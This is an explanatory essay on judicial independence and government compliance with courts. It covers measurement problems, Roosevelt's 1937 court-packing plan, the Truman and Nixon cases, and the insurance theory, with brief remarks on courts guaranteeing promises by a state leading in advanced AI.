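# Judicial independence and why governments obey courts, from 1937 to guarantees about AI

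## What judicial independence and compliance mean, and why obedience is a puzzle

Judicial independence is the ability of judges to decide cases against the wishes of the people in power and to have those decisions take effect. It matters most where courts have judicial review, the power to set aside laws or government acts that conflict with a higher law, usually a constitution. The US Supreme Court claimed that power over federal statutes in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. By 2011, more than 80 percent of the world's constitutions included some form of judicial review (Sobreira, *How Courts Die*, 2026).

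Courts exercise this power without any force of their own. Alexander Hamilton, one of the main advocates of the proposed US Constitution, observed in *The Federalist 78* (May 1788) that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". He still wanted judges to declare void any law that contradicted the constitution, because limits on a legislature would otherwise have no effect. The weakest branch therefore had to restrain the other two, even though it depended on the executive to carry out its decisions.

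Hamilton's answer to this weakness was permanent tenure. A judge whom nobody can dismiss is freer to rule against a president, but still depends on the president's officials to carry out the ruling. Many governments comply with such rulings, sometimes even when doing so seriously disrupts their plans, and it is not obvious why. Political scientists have proposed several explanations. One, the insurance theory, is that politicians protect courts because they expect to lose power and will then need protection themselves. Another is that voters punish governments for defying courts they trust.

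The answer also matters to lenders, investors and minorities, who have more reason to believe a government's promise if a court can hold the government to it. A court could likewise make it easier to believe a state ahead in advanced AI (a leading state) that promised a share of the benefits to states behind it (trailing states). But trailing states would have little reason to believe the promise if the leading state could ignore the court, or choose its judges, once keeping the promise became expensive.

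### The basic terms

Formal independence means the protections judges have on paper, such as fixed terms, secure pay and rules about who appoints them. For example, American federal judges serve "during good behaviour", which in practice means for life. Actual independence is how far judges decide against those in power, and how far those rulings take effect. A court shows actual independence when it strikes down a tax the government badly wants and the treasury stops collecting it.

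Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, divide actual independence into autonomy and influence. Judges are autonomous if their decisions follow their own honest view of the case. They have influence if those decisions also change what happens. On this account, influence requires autonomy, because a judge who merely passes on someone else's wishes does not cause the outcome. But autonomous judges may lack influence, for example if they write honest opinions that every ministry ignores.

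Compliance means doing what a ruling requires, in full and on time. If a court orders the government to release a detainee by Friday, the government fails to comply if it releases the detainee three months later, or if it releases the detainee on time but makes a new arrest at the prison gate on the same grounds.

The remaining terms describe what governments do to courts. Court-packing is adding seats, or forcing vacancies, so that the government can choose a new majority. A government with four supporters on a court of nine needs two extra seats to hold six of the eleven votes. Lowering the retirement age can have the same effect if the judges it wants to replace are old enough. Jurisdiction stripping takes away a court's power to decide a class of cases, as when a legislature bars all challenges to emergency decrees. A captured court keeps its formal powers but reliably decides for those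 who control its membership. For example, it might annul the by-laws of opposition mayors every month but never a government decree. Sobreira prefers the word "tamed" because governments use such courts as well as seizing them.

### Two ways to escape a court

A government that expects to lose in court can disobey the ruling, or it can change the court to avoid the ruling. Much depends on how concentrated executive power is. It is concentrated when one leader or party controls both the executive and the legislature, and perhaps also has a constitutional majority, which is enough votes to amend the constitution (in Hungary, two thirds of parliament). In Hamilton's argument, the legislature holds the purse and the executive holds the sword. A party that controls both can usually rewrite the statutes that govern the courts, and with a constitutional majority it can also rewrite the constitutional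 protections above those statutes. Hamilton anticipated some of this. He argued that liberty had little to fear from the judiciary alone but everything to fear from its union with another branch, and that judges would need unusual courage to resist violations that a popular majority had demanded.

Even a weak executive can disobey a court, since doing so requires no vote in the legislature. But anyone can see when the deadline in a published order has passed and the government has not acted. Lower-level officials must choose whether to obey the minister or the judge, and some will worry about their own liability under the next government. Defiance also gets rid of only one ruling, and the government faces the same choice with the next.

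Changing the court takes more preparation, but a government may have to do it only once, and the change is harder to see. Haggard and Tiede (2024), in *The Global Assault on the Judiciary*, drew on data from 98 countries over 31 years and found that governments usually proceed in small steps, through ordinary legislation or constitutional amendments that the public may at first accept as legitimate. The changes are often technical enough to hide their political purpose. A new rule on who may file a case, or on which committee nominates judges, does not draw mass protests. Sobreira similarly argues that no single step is large enough for the opposition to rally people against, and that those who object early sound paranoid.

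The government's innocent explanation may be true. Courts with rising caseloads need more judges, and Haggard and Tiede accept that reform may be justified where judges serve their own interests. To judge the explanation, an observer has to look at the timing of the reform, who gets the new appointments and what other changes come with it, and the delay favours the government.

A government also gains more from capturing a court than from defying it, since a defied court remains a nuisance. Sobreira lists four uses for a captured court. It can approve laws of doubtful constitutionality, bring about constitutional changes that the government could not get through the political process, obstruct later governments that try to reverse course, and help the incumbents stay in office. The government can also obey a captured court perfectly without giving anything up.

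The second route is still politically difficult in some places. In 2023 the Israeli government proposed giving politicians the power to appoint judges and limiting judges' power to strike down laws, which drew large protests throughout the year. Early in 2024 the Israeli Supreme Court struck down an amendment that was part of the programme. Haggard and Tiede find that attacks on courts are most likely where other checks, such as legislative oversight, have already weakened and where populists govern. This fits the argument that opposition makes attacking courts harder, since fewer people in such places can still object.

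### Why a high compliance rate can mislead

Judges who expect the government to defy a ruling or retaliate for it may avoid the cases that would provoke it. This makes the most natural test of a court's power, counting how often the government obeys, unreliable.

Suppose that in one year a court hears 100 cases in which the judges privately believe the government has broken the law. In 60 of them the government has little at stake and would obey 57 of the 60 adverse rulings. In the other 40 it cares a great deal and would defy every adverse ruling. A bold court rules against the government in all 100 cases. A cautious court does so only in the 60 minor ones, and in the other 40 it dismisses the case on procedural grounds or decides for the government. Suppose also that a powerful court in another country hears the same 100 disputes, but its government would obey 95 of 100 adverse rulings.

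| Court | Rulings against the government | Rulings obeyed | Compliance rate | Disputes that end as the judges think the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 57 | 57% | 57 |
| Cautious | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57 |
| Powerful | 100 | 95 | 95% | 95 |

The cautious court and the powerful court have the same compliance rate, though the powerful one restrains its government in 38 more disputes, including most of those the government cares about. The bold court and the cautious court have very different compliance rates, though they restrain their governments equally in practice. This is the selection problem. As Ríos-Figueroa and Staton explain, a court can have a very high compliance rate because it never orders anything the government would refuse to do.

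Reading every judgment would not fully solve this, because plaintiffs also choose whether to sue. People who think a lawsuit against the government is futile may never file one, and then there is no judgment in which to find even the cautious court's evasions. The record can also make a strong court look weak. Hamilton expected legislators to moderate unjust bills when they foresaw trouble from the courts. If they often do, a strong court will seldom need to rule against the government, and a short list of government defeats could mean either that judges fear the government or that politicians respect the court.

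Non-compliance is ambiguous too, though I would not lean on this as heavily.

*Rational Remedies* (2019) examines orders meant to make states comply with their international obligations. Judges often do not know exactly how a state should change a policy, so they word the order loosely to let the state use local knowledge. Looser wording puts less pressure on the government and lowers compliance, but it may still be a sensible way to handle a hard task. A government's failure to meet a deadline in such a case is weaker evidence of a weak court than its refusal to release a prisoner.

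### How researchers measure independence

The oldest approach is to code constitutional rules on tenure, appointment, removal and pay, and combine them into an index of formal independence. The texts are easy to obtain, but the index is a poor guide to behaviour. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton reviewed 13 cross-national measures and found that formal and actual independence correlated weakly at best, and in some cases negatively. Even the formal indices did not agree strongly with one another. Hilbink (2012) argues that formal protection may enable judges to challenge powerful people but does not by itself lead them to do so.

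Some rules may still matter. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, find that only the rules on selecting and removing judges improve independence in practice, and that they work in combination. This is plausible, since a neutral appointment process protects little if a president can dismiss the judge a month later. Vallbé (2026), in *Institutions of Independence?*, also finds that conditions matter for judicial councils, the bodies that manage judges' appointments and careers in many countries. Across 47 European and neighbouring countries from 1945 to 2025, councils were associated with greater compliance only where judges dominated the council, the council had real powers, and politics was transparent. An index that awards a point for having a council would not capture these conditions.

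Expert surveys are designed to measure behaviour directly. The best known comes from V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg, which asks country specialists to rate courts on five-point scales, with some series going back to 1789. The specialists rate how often the high court's decisions in important cases merely reflect the government's wishes, regardless of what the judges sincerely think of the legal record. They also rate how often the government complies with important high court decisions "with which it disagrees". That last phrase excludes rulings the government welcomed, but the measure still misses rulings that judges were afraid to make, so a cautious court and a powerful one could receive the same compliance score.

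The independence question should distinguish them, provided the experts can tell what judges sincerely think. But if a government fills a court with judges who share its views, those judges follow their sincere opinion when they rule in its favour, so an expert who read the question literally could rate a captured court as independent. V-Dem's court-packing question covers only increases in the number of judgeships, so a government that forces vacancies would not show up there.

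*Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* offers a measure that better accounts for judges who share the government's views. It counts how often courts alter or invalidate the sitting government's policy when they have the opportunity. A decision against President Obama's health care law while he was in office would have counted. A court that fully agreed with the government, for whatever reason, would score close to zero. This measure also has a selection problem, because a government that drafts its laws carefully for fear of the court will have few of them invalidated.

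Each indicator of judicial independence is flawed in a different way, so *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (Linzer and Staton, 2015) combines eight of them in a statistical model covering 200 countries. The model estimates independence, which nobody observes directly, from what the indicators have in common, and gives a margin of uncertainty for each country and year. Some of the indicators are quite indirect, such as the share of a country's money that people keep in banks rather than in cash. This is (M2 − C)/M2, where M2 is the broad money supply and C is the currency outside banks. If people hold 20 of every 100 units as cash, the score is 0.8. The reasoning is that people trust banks more when they believe that courts and other institutions will protect their property.

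Combining indicators reduces random error but cannot add information that none of them contains. Four of the eight indicators lacked data for more than two thirds of the country-years. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton had already warned that gaps and errors are both more common in poorer states, so researchers who check one measure against another mostly do so in countries where the measures were likely to agree anyway. Researchers would instead need case-by-case data on what judges avoided as well as what they decided, and nobody had assembled such data worldwide at the time of Ríos-Figueroa and Staton's review. A single well-documented confrontation, in which a court refused a government something it badly wanted, can therefore be better evidence of why governments obey than a compliance rate.

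## 1937 to 1974: Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, and the presidents who obeyed it

The US Constitution does not fix the size of the Supreme Court, so Congress can change it by ordinary statute, and by 1869 it had done so several times. Some changes reflected the country's growth, as in 1837, when Congress added two seats for new western circuits. Others were partisan. In 1801 an outgoing Congress cut the Court from six seats to five to deny Thomas Jefferson an appointment, but the next Congress repealed the law before any seat fell vacant. In 1866 Congress lowered the number to seven so that President Andrew Johnson could not nominate anyone, then restored two seats after Ulysses Grant won the presidency. As The Nation recounts, the Court ruled against the government's paper money on the day Grant nominated two justices, and reversed that ruling after they joined. Congress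 also stripped the Court of jurisdiction in a pending case. The army was holding William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for articles against military rule in the defeated South, and members of Congress feared that the justices would use his appeal to strike down the laws that authorized it. In 1868, after the Court had heard argument, Congress repealed the statute under which he had appealed. In *Ex parte McCardle* (1869) the justices unanimously accepted that they could no longer decide the case.

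### The New Deal in court, 1935 and 1936

Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, with about a third of the workforce unemployed, and began the New Deal, a programme of federal regulation, subsidies and relief. Cushman (2013) points out in *The Court-Packing Plan as Symptom, Casualty, and Cause of Gridlock* that most of it passed Congress with bipartisan support and few dissenting votes. The obstacle was the Supreme Court. Four of the nine justices (Butler, McReynolds, Sutherland and Van Devanter) opposed almost all of the programme and three (Brandeis, Cardozo and Stone) usually supported it, so close cases depended on Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts. The administration put off test cases for as long as it could, but from January 1935 it lost a series of them.

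| Date | What the Court struck down | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 1935 | Federal controls on oil produced above state quotas | 8–1 |
| 6 May 1935 | Pensions for railway workers | 5–4 |
| 27 May 1935 | The National Industrial Recovery Act, the main plan for industry | 9–0 |
| 27 May 1935 | Debt relief for farmers | 9–0 |
| 6 January 1936 | The Agricultural Adjustment Act, the main plan for farming | 6–3 |
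| 18 May 1936 | Regulation of the coal industry | 5–4 |
| 1 June 1936 | New York State's minimum wage for women | 5–4 |

We learn more about obedience from a case the government won in February 1935 than from any of these defeats. Many contracts and government bonds promised payment in gold, and Congress had cancelled those promises in 1933. A ruling for the creditors threatened to add nearly $70 billion to the country's debts. *The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan* (Leuchtenburg, 1966) describes what Roosevelt had ready in case he lost. One draft asked Congress to withdraw the right to sue the government for more than the face value of its bonds. Another was a proclamation of emergency that would have blocked payment at the old gold value for 90 days. In a radio address, Roosevelt would have told the country that he could not "stand idly by" while the decision took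 effect. His attorney general, Homer Cummings, talked of adding justices at once. Within a few weeks, the administration had considered defiance, jurisdiction stripping and court-packing.

Roosevelt never gave the speech, because the government won by five votes to four. In the case about the government's own bonds, Hughes wrote that Congress had broken a promise it had no power to break, but that the bondholder had shown no loss and could recover nothing. The ruling therefore required nothing of Roosevelt. The gold cases illustrate the selection problem because they do not count against the Court in any compliance rate, even though the president had been prepared to defy it. It is unknown whether Hughes was trying to avoid that defiance.

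The minimum-wage decision of June 1936 convinced Roosevelt that he had to act. It struck down a state law, though the Court's defenders had argued that it objected only to federal social laws and would let the states pass their own. Roosevelt said nothing about the Court during his re-election campaign. In November he won nearly 61 percent of the popular vote and 523 electoral votes to 8, and the new House of Representatives had 333 Democrats and 89 Republicans, according to the history website Bunk. Cases on the Social Security Act and the Wagner Act, which protected trade unions, were on their way to the Court, and most legal analysts expected the government to lose both.

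### The bill of 5 February 1937

Roosevelt's party held more than two thirds of both chambers, enough to propose a constitutional amendment, but he doubted that this would help. In a letter reproduced in Carson and Kleinerman's *A switch in time saves nine* (2002), he put the chance of a two-thirds vote in that session at fifty-fifty, since legislators who agreed on the aim would disagree on the wording. Three quarters of the states would then have had to ratify the text, and he expected ratification to drag on past the 1940 election. In practice, then, he lacked the majority needed to amend the Constitution, but an ordinary statute could still change the number of justices.

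The bill Roosevelt sent to Congress on 5 February 1937 would have let him appoint a new justice, up to six in all, for each one who had turned 70, had served ten years and did not retire within six months. He could also have added up to 44 judges to the lower federal courts on the same terms. Six justices were already over 70, so the Court could have grown to 15 at once. The three justices who reliably supported the New Deal and six new appointees would have made a majority of nine.

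Roosevelt rejected every proposal to settle for fewer seats. Historians have often attributed this to stubbornness, according to the abstract of Cushman (2013), *Court-Packing and Compromise*. The refusals are easier to understand given that he needed at least four extra seats for a majority that did not depend on Hughes or Roberts. Two would have given him only five reliable votes out of 11, and three only six out of 12.

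### Why a president with so large a majority lost

Most observers expected the bill to pass. An informal count in the House in February found a majority of about 100 for it, and in late March *Time* magazine reported that leading opponents privately conceded that it would pass the Senate too. Unpopularity alone therefore does not explain the bill's defeat.

The plan failed partly because Roosevelt's majority was less united than it looked. He had not told his party's leaders about the bill before announcing it. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, a Democrat, thought it unconstitutional and refused to support it, so the administration had to start in the Senate. Republicans there mostly kept quiet and let Democrats fight each other. Burton Wheeler, a Democrat from Montana who had supported much of the New Deal, led the opposition.

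Roosevelt had also told Congress that ageing judges had fallen behind with their work, which was easy to check. Hughes replied in a letter, which Wheeler read to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the Court was up to date and that more justices would slow it down, because there would be more people to consult and convince. By then Roosevelt had used a radio talk on 9 March to move to his real argument, that the Court's majority was wrong about the Constitution. But opponents could now say that he had tried to mislead the country.

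Public opinion gave Roosevelt little help. *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court* (Caldeira 1987) relies mainly on 18 Gallup polls of national samples, taken between early February and 10 June. On average, about 39 percent supported the plan and 46 percent opposed it. Gallup's *A Supreme Court Power Play* gives 47 percent for and 53 percent against in March, figures that evidently leave out people with no opinion. Seventy percent of Democrats were in favour and 92 percent of Republicans were against. In a separate sample of lawyers, 77 percent were against. Lawyers mattered more than their numbers would suggest because, as Braga (2019) argues, bar associations could speak with authority on the constitutional questions, while the labour unions that backed the plan could not.

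Caldeira concludes that the justices' own conduct and the press strongly influenced these opinions. Still, opposition never reached half of those polled. A Democratic senator could have voted either way without angering a clear majority of voters, so the polls alone cannot explain the result.

The biggest change that spring was in the Court's behaviour. On 29 March it upheld a Washington State minimum-wage law much like the New York law it had struck down. It upheld the Wagner Act on 12 April and the Social Security Act on 24 May. Congress had meanwhile passed a law that let justices retire on full pay, and on 18 May Van Devanter, one of the four conservatives, announced that he would retire. According to Carson and Kleinerman, Wheeler and another senator had asked him to time the announcement for the day of the Judiciary Committee's vote. The committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill that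 day, and its report in June called for a rejection so emphatic that no one would try such a measure again. Many senators saw no reason to continue a damaging fight over a court that was now deciding as the president wished.

Leuchtenburg (1985), in *FDR's Court-Packing Plan*, argues that a revised bill, little different from the first, came very close to passing that summer. It raised the age to 75 and limited extra appointments to one a year. Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, managed the bill, and some senators had personally promised him their votes. When he died of a heart attack on 14 July, the bill lost its majority. On 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send it back to committee. Time's *Requiescat in Committee* describes how the bill's opponents insisted on attaching the replacement to a minor bill that the House had already passed, so that Roosevelt's supporters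 there could not put the new seats back. The law that Roosevelt signed in August added no judges.

If Leuchtenburg is right about the summer, 1937 does not prove that American politicians would never pack the Court. The 70 to 20 vote came after the plan had already lost its chance of passing. If Robinson had lived and the justices had issued a few more hostile rulings, Congress might have enlarged the Court.

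### Whether the Court gave way

In the spring of 1937 people joked that "a switch in time saved nine", meaning that Roberts had changed sides to save the nine-member Court. He had voted to strike down New York's minimum wage in June 1936, then voted to uphold Washington's in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. If he switched under threat, the episode shows that politicians can control a court without packing it.

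The announcement of Roosevelt's plan cannot have caused Roberts's vote in *Parrish*, because the justices had voted privately seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 1936. Roberts voted to uphold the law, but the result was a 4–4 tie because Stone, whose support the justices expected, was ill. After Roosevelt announced his plan, the Court held back its decision until 29 March 1937 to avoid appearing to surrender to him.

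Historians who favour an external explanation point to the election instead. Leuchtenburg, in Smithsonian magazine's *When Franklin Roosevelt Clashed With the Supreme Court—and Lost*, accepts that the plan could not have caused the *Parrish* vote. He suggests that the landslide may have persuaded Roberts that the president spoke for the nation, or that criticism from other lawyers may have affected him, but admits that no document settles the matter. He thinks the plan very likely did influence the later votes on the Wagner and Social Security Acts. Those votes went much further than *Parrish* because they accepted a large expansion of federal power, and Roberts cast them while Congress was considering the plan.

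*Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (Ho and Quinn, 2010) summarises the internal explanation, whose leading defender is Cushman. On this view the law had been changing gradually. Roberts himself had written the opinion in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), which let a state fix the price of milk, and a judge who accepted price controls was not far from accepting wage controls. The later statutes were also better drafted, and government lawyers chose better cases. Congressional resistance to the plan was strong before *Parrish* came out, so the justices had reason to doubt the threat. Roberts's own later explanation was that New York had not asked the Court to overrule the precedent that stood in its way, and he had been unwilling to pretend that it did not apply. Critics have found this unconvincing, since he could have voted to overrule the precedent anyway.

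Ho and Quinn tried to establish whether there was a sudden change at all. They collected 2,813 votes from the 334 divided cases in the terms from 1931 to 1940 (a term begins in October and takes the name of that year). Their model places each justice at a point on a line, so that justices who often vote together are close to each other. The probability that a justice votes with the majority in a given case is

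P = Φ(a + b·x),

where x is the justice's position, a reflects how lopsided the vote was, b reflects how closely the split followed the line, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When b is close to zero the case reveals little about where anyone stands. A murder appeal in which Stone and Cardozo sided with McReynolds therefore has almost no effect on the estimates, while *Nebbia*, with its usual alliances, counts for a lot.

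The same data show the main result in a simple measure, the share of divided cases in which Roberts agreed with all three liberals or with all four conservatives.

| Term | Divided cases | With all three liberals | With all four conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (from February 1932) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
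| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

The jump in the 1936 term is far too large to be chance. Ho and Quinn then tested a break at each of 61 cases, and the best fit was early in the 1936 term, around the time of the election and before the plan. They also found that Roberts drifted back towards the conservatives after 1937, but this is less certain because so many new justices arrived that his movement is hard to tell from theirs.

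These results are hard to explain by gradual change alone. If better drafting and better lawyers explain the change, they must have improved very suddenly, and Roberts's later drift is puzzling. But the table also partly supports Cushman's side. In the first few months of his voting data, Roberts agreed with the liberals as often as he did in 1936, though in only 12 cases, so the unusual period may have been 1934 and 1935. Ho and Quinn also acknowledge that voting records cannot reveal motives. The evidence seems to fit best with some response to the election, though a different set of cases could have produced part of the same pattern.

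Carson and Kleinerman go further and argue that Roosevelt got what he wanted from the plan. They model it as a game in which the president moves first and can propose court-packing, propose an amendment or do nothing. Congressional leaders then either send the proposal to a vote or stall it. The Court, not knowing which they will do, either keeps striking down laws or starts to defer. If the Court stays hostile, the leaders cannot stall the bill for long, and it passes. The justices therefore defer, which lets the leaders keep stalling. This account is plausible for April and May but fits December badly, since Roberts had voted before the first move in the game. It also doesn't explain why Roosevelt kept fighting until July, after the Court had given him the rulings he needed.

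### Ordinary vacancies, and Dahl's argument

Roosevelt soon had his majority without any new seats. Hugo Black replaced Van Devanter in August 1937, and Stanley Reed replaced Sutherland the following January. The law professor Vladeck, in *The Switch in Time That Saved Nine*, counts a 7–2 majority sympathetic to the New Deal by the end of that term. By July 1941 Roosevelt had appointed every justice to his seat except Roberts, who was by then one of the Court's most conservative members, though he had hardly been one in 1937. Ho and Quinn conclude that these appointments explain the Court's long-term change far more than Roberts's shift does.

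The government had partly caused its own problem by halving the pensions of retired justices in an economy law of 1933. The cut seems to have persuaded Van Devanter and Sutherland to stay. Restoring the pensions was far easier than fighting over the bill, and it led to a vacancy within three months.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, built a general theory on this kind of turnover in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957). He argued that the Court seldom resists a lasting national majority for long, because that majority chooses the justices. A vacancy had arisen about every 22 months, so a president could expect two in a term. If vacancies occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in four years is e^(−48/22), or about 11 percent. Roosevelt had none in his first term, and on Dahl's account this delay largely caused the confrontation of 1937.

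Dahl tested the claim on the 78 cases in which the Court had struck down provisions of federal law. Many of the laws were old and their supporters had probably left office, so he concentrated on the 38 cases decided within four years of a law's enactment. Twenty-three of these concerned major policies, and Congress eventually got its way in 17 of them, through a new statute, a constitutional amendment or a change of mind on the Court. Ura's *Majoritarian Judicial Review* describes the research that grew out of this idea. Much of that research portrays judges as partners of the governing coalition who can strike down outdated laws or force reluctant states to follow national policy.

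"Eventually" could mean more than twenty years, however. The Court struck down a federal ban on child labour in 1918 and did not accept one until 1941, when the children the first ban was meant to protect were adults. Jonathan Casper, in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* (1976), objected that Dahl had counted only federal statutes, leaving out state and local laws and cases in which the Court changed the effect of a statute by interpreting it. Dahl's figures also ended before most of the work of the Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren, which struck down federal provisions much more often. The figures have a selection problem too, since the Court could have struck down few statutes because it feared Congress.

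Ura contrasts Dahl's view with a rival one in which voters who trust the courts punish politicians for attacking them. The two theories address different questions. Dahl's can explain why a court and a government rarely clash, but not why a government obeys when they do.

### Truman and the steel mills, Nixon and the tapes

Two later presidents lost cases that mattered greatly to them, before courts that included their own appointees, and both obeyed. Both were politically weak at the time, and Congress would not have protected them if they had refused. Roosevelt had large majorities in Congress when he prepared to defy the Court in 1935. The later cases are therefore better evidence of how weak presidents respond to adverse rulings than of how strong ones would.

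In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and the steelworkers' union about to strike, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute gave Truman this power. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him. He returned the mills the same day, and the workers began a strike that lasted 53 days.

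Keeping the mills would have been difficult. The companies' own managers had been running them for the government, and Truman would have had to replace them if they obeyed the Court. The order named Sawyer, who risked punishment for contempt if he ignored it, and the companies could have sued for damages. Members of the House had already introduced resolutions to impeach Truman. He had also announced in March that he would not run again, so he had few favours left to offer. He could lawfully have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. He disliked that law and did not use it, but because it was available, he could less easily argue that national survival depended on disobeying the Court.

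Richard Nixon had much more to lose by obeying. A special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair, in which men working for Nixon's re-election campaign had broken into the Democratic Party's offices, wanted recordings of White House conversations. Nixon had already learned that resistance could anger the public. In October 1973, when the first special prosecutor refused to stop seeking tapes through the courts, Nixon had him dismissed, and the attorney general and his deputy left office because they would not carry out the order. The reaction was so strong that within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings a court had ordered him to produce.

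On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled against him again, by eight votes to none, in *United States v. Nixon*. He had appointed three of the eight, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion. Nixon's lawyer had avoided promising that the president would comply, and the Court could not take the tapes from the White House by force. Nixon announced that evening that he would comply. Three days later the House Judiciary Committee approved a first article of impeachment, for obstruction of justice, by 27 votes to 11, with six Republicans in the majority.

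If Nixon had defied the Court, the House could have added that to its charges against him, and it would not have needed the tapes to prove it. He also needed 34 votes in the Senate to stay in office, and defiance would have forced Republican senators to defend open disobedience of a unanimous Court. He obeyed, but one of the recordings, which he released on 5 August, showed that within days of the break-in he had tried to use the CIA to block the investigation. His remaining support in Congress collapsed, and he resigned on 9 August.

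## From 1975: the theory that politicians protect courts as insurance, and its tests

Dahl's theory does not explain why politicians put up with judges their rivals chose, or why they create strong courts. From 1975, several scholars tried to explain both by what politicians gain from a court that can rule against them. Most arrived at some version of the insurance theory.

### Courts that make bargains last

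In a 1975 article, the economist William Landes and the law professor Richard Posner treated laws as bargains between legislators and interest groups, as Ginsburg (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*. A group will offer more for a law that lasts. Suppose a subsidy is worth $10 million a year to sugar growers. If they expect judges to reinterpret the law in two years to please a new legislature, they will offer votes and donations worth at most $20 million. If they expect judges to apply the law as originally intended for ten years, it is worth up to $100 million to them, ignoring interest. Legislators who protect judges can therefore get more for each law they pass, which gives them a reason to accept some rulings they dislike.

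The weak point is that a new legislature can end the subsidy without the judges' help by repealing the law. It also controls the judges' budget. Ginsburg accepts that a court can stop officials from ignoring a bargain, but doubts that it can stop a later legislature from cancelling one.

The argument works better for promises in a constitution, because they are harder to repeal. Whittington, a political scientist at Princeton, notes that judicial review may help officials make believable promises to powerful people who would otherwise threaten their position. Those people's power is important in this version because a government has little reason to reassure anyone who cannot hurt it.

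### Politicians who expect to lose

In 1994, Mark Ramseyer, a specialist in Japanese law, shifted attention to elections. Japan's constitution promises judges independence, much as the American one does, but he argued that Japanese judges had less of it in practice. The Liberal Democratic Party had governed Japan continuously from 1955 to 1993. As Popova (2012) recounts in *Judges and Politicians*, Ramseyer's explanation is that the party did not expect to go into opposition, so it did not need courts that would protect it there. American parties lose power every few years, so each has reason to want judges the other cannot control.

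Ginsburg draws two conditions from Ramseyer's argument. Politicians must expect elections to continue and think they are likely to lose. Even then, protecting courts has a drawback. Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, quotes Ramseyer's admission that politicians who must govern with their predecessors' judges will have less influence over policy while in office.

Ginsburg applied this reasoning to the people who write constitutions, and called judicial review a form of insurance. These people choose the institutions first and face the voters afterwards, so they do not know whether they will end up in government or in opposition. They should want judicial review if

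probability of losing × cost of losing > cost of the judges' restraint.

Suppose losing would do a party 50 units of harm and restraint by judges would do it 20. The party should want a strong court if its chance of losing is 60 percent, which makes the expected harm from losing 30, but not if the chance is 30 percent, which makes it 15. Restraint does the party less harm if the judges are likely to share its views.

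France fits the theory well. Charles de Gaulle, who was confident of his popularity, built the 1958 constitution around a strong executive. Its Constitutional Council could review laws only before they took effect, and only a few office-holders could ask it to do so. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small and governed in a coalition, gave minority groups in parliament the right to bring cases. Opposition legislators have often used that right since. The political scientist Jodi Finkel gives a similar explanation for Mexico, where a party that had governed since 1929 gave the Supreme Court new powers of judicial review in 1994. The party lost the presidency six years later.

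The insurance theory also predicts that strong courts will appear where no party dominates, since a dominant party expects to govern and doesn't want courts to constrain it. A rival theory, that constitution-makers wanted courts mainly to reassure minorities, predicts the strongest courts where one party dominates, because minorities there have the most to fear.

### Why the winner keeps obeying

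After an election, the winner knows it will govern for that term, and it commands the officials who carry out court rulings. Aydın therefore asks why a government that had strengthened a court would expect a hostile successor to respect that court.

Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argues that competing parties use the court to restrain each other. Each obeys while in power because it expects to need the court later. He concludes that this restraint lasts only if the political system is competitive enough, judges are moderate, and the parties dislike risk and care about the future.

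An invented example, much simpler than real politics, shows how these conditions depend on one another. Two parties compete for power in every period, with these payoffs:

| | Party in power | Party out of power |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 10 | −6 |
| Independent court | 7 | −1 |

Suppose a party has probability p of holding power in each later period. Without a court it can expect 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6, per period. With a court it can expect 7p − (1 − p), or 8p − 1. The court is worth the difference, 5 − 8p, to the party.

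Obeying costs the governing party 3 today, because it gets 7 instead of 10. But a single act of defiance destroys the court for good. Let d be the weight the party gives to the next period, so that d = 0.9 means it values a payoff next period at 90 percent of the same payoff now. The weights on all future periods add up to d/(1 − d), so the party obeys if

(5 − 8p) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 3.

This simplifies to d ≥ 3/(8(1 − p)).

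| Chance of holding power (p) | Value of the court per period | Weight on the next period needed for obedience (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.625 or more | 0 or less | No patience is enough |

The court survives only if both parties obey it when they govern, so the outcome depends on the stronger one. If that party has a 60 percent chance of holding power, it will obey only if it is extremely patient, while its rival, with a 40 percent chance, would obey quite readily. Above 62.5 percent, the stronger party will defy the court however patient it is. A state that led in advanced AI and expected to keep its lead would be in much the same position as the stronger party.

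The payoffs already account for risk aversion. The court takes 3 from the party in power and gives 5 to the party out of power, because protection from disaster matters more to the loser than a little extra power does to the winner. If the court gave the loser only 3, its value to a party with probability p of holding power would be 3 − 6p per period, which is zero at even odds.

Judges also have to be moderate. If their rulings cut the governing party's payoff to 5 instead of 7, the court is worth 5 − 10p per period. Even two equally matched parties would then gain nothing by keeping it.

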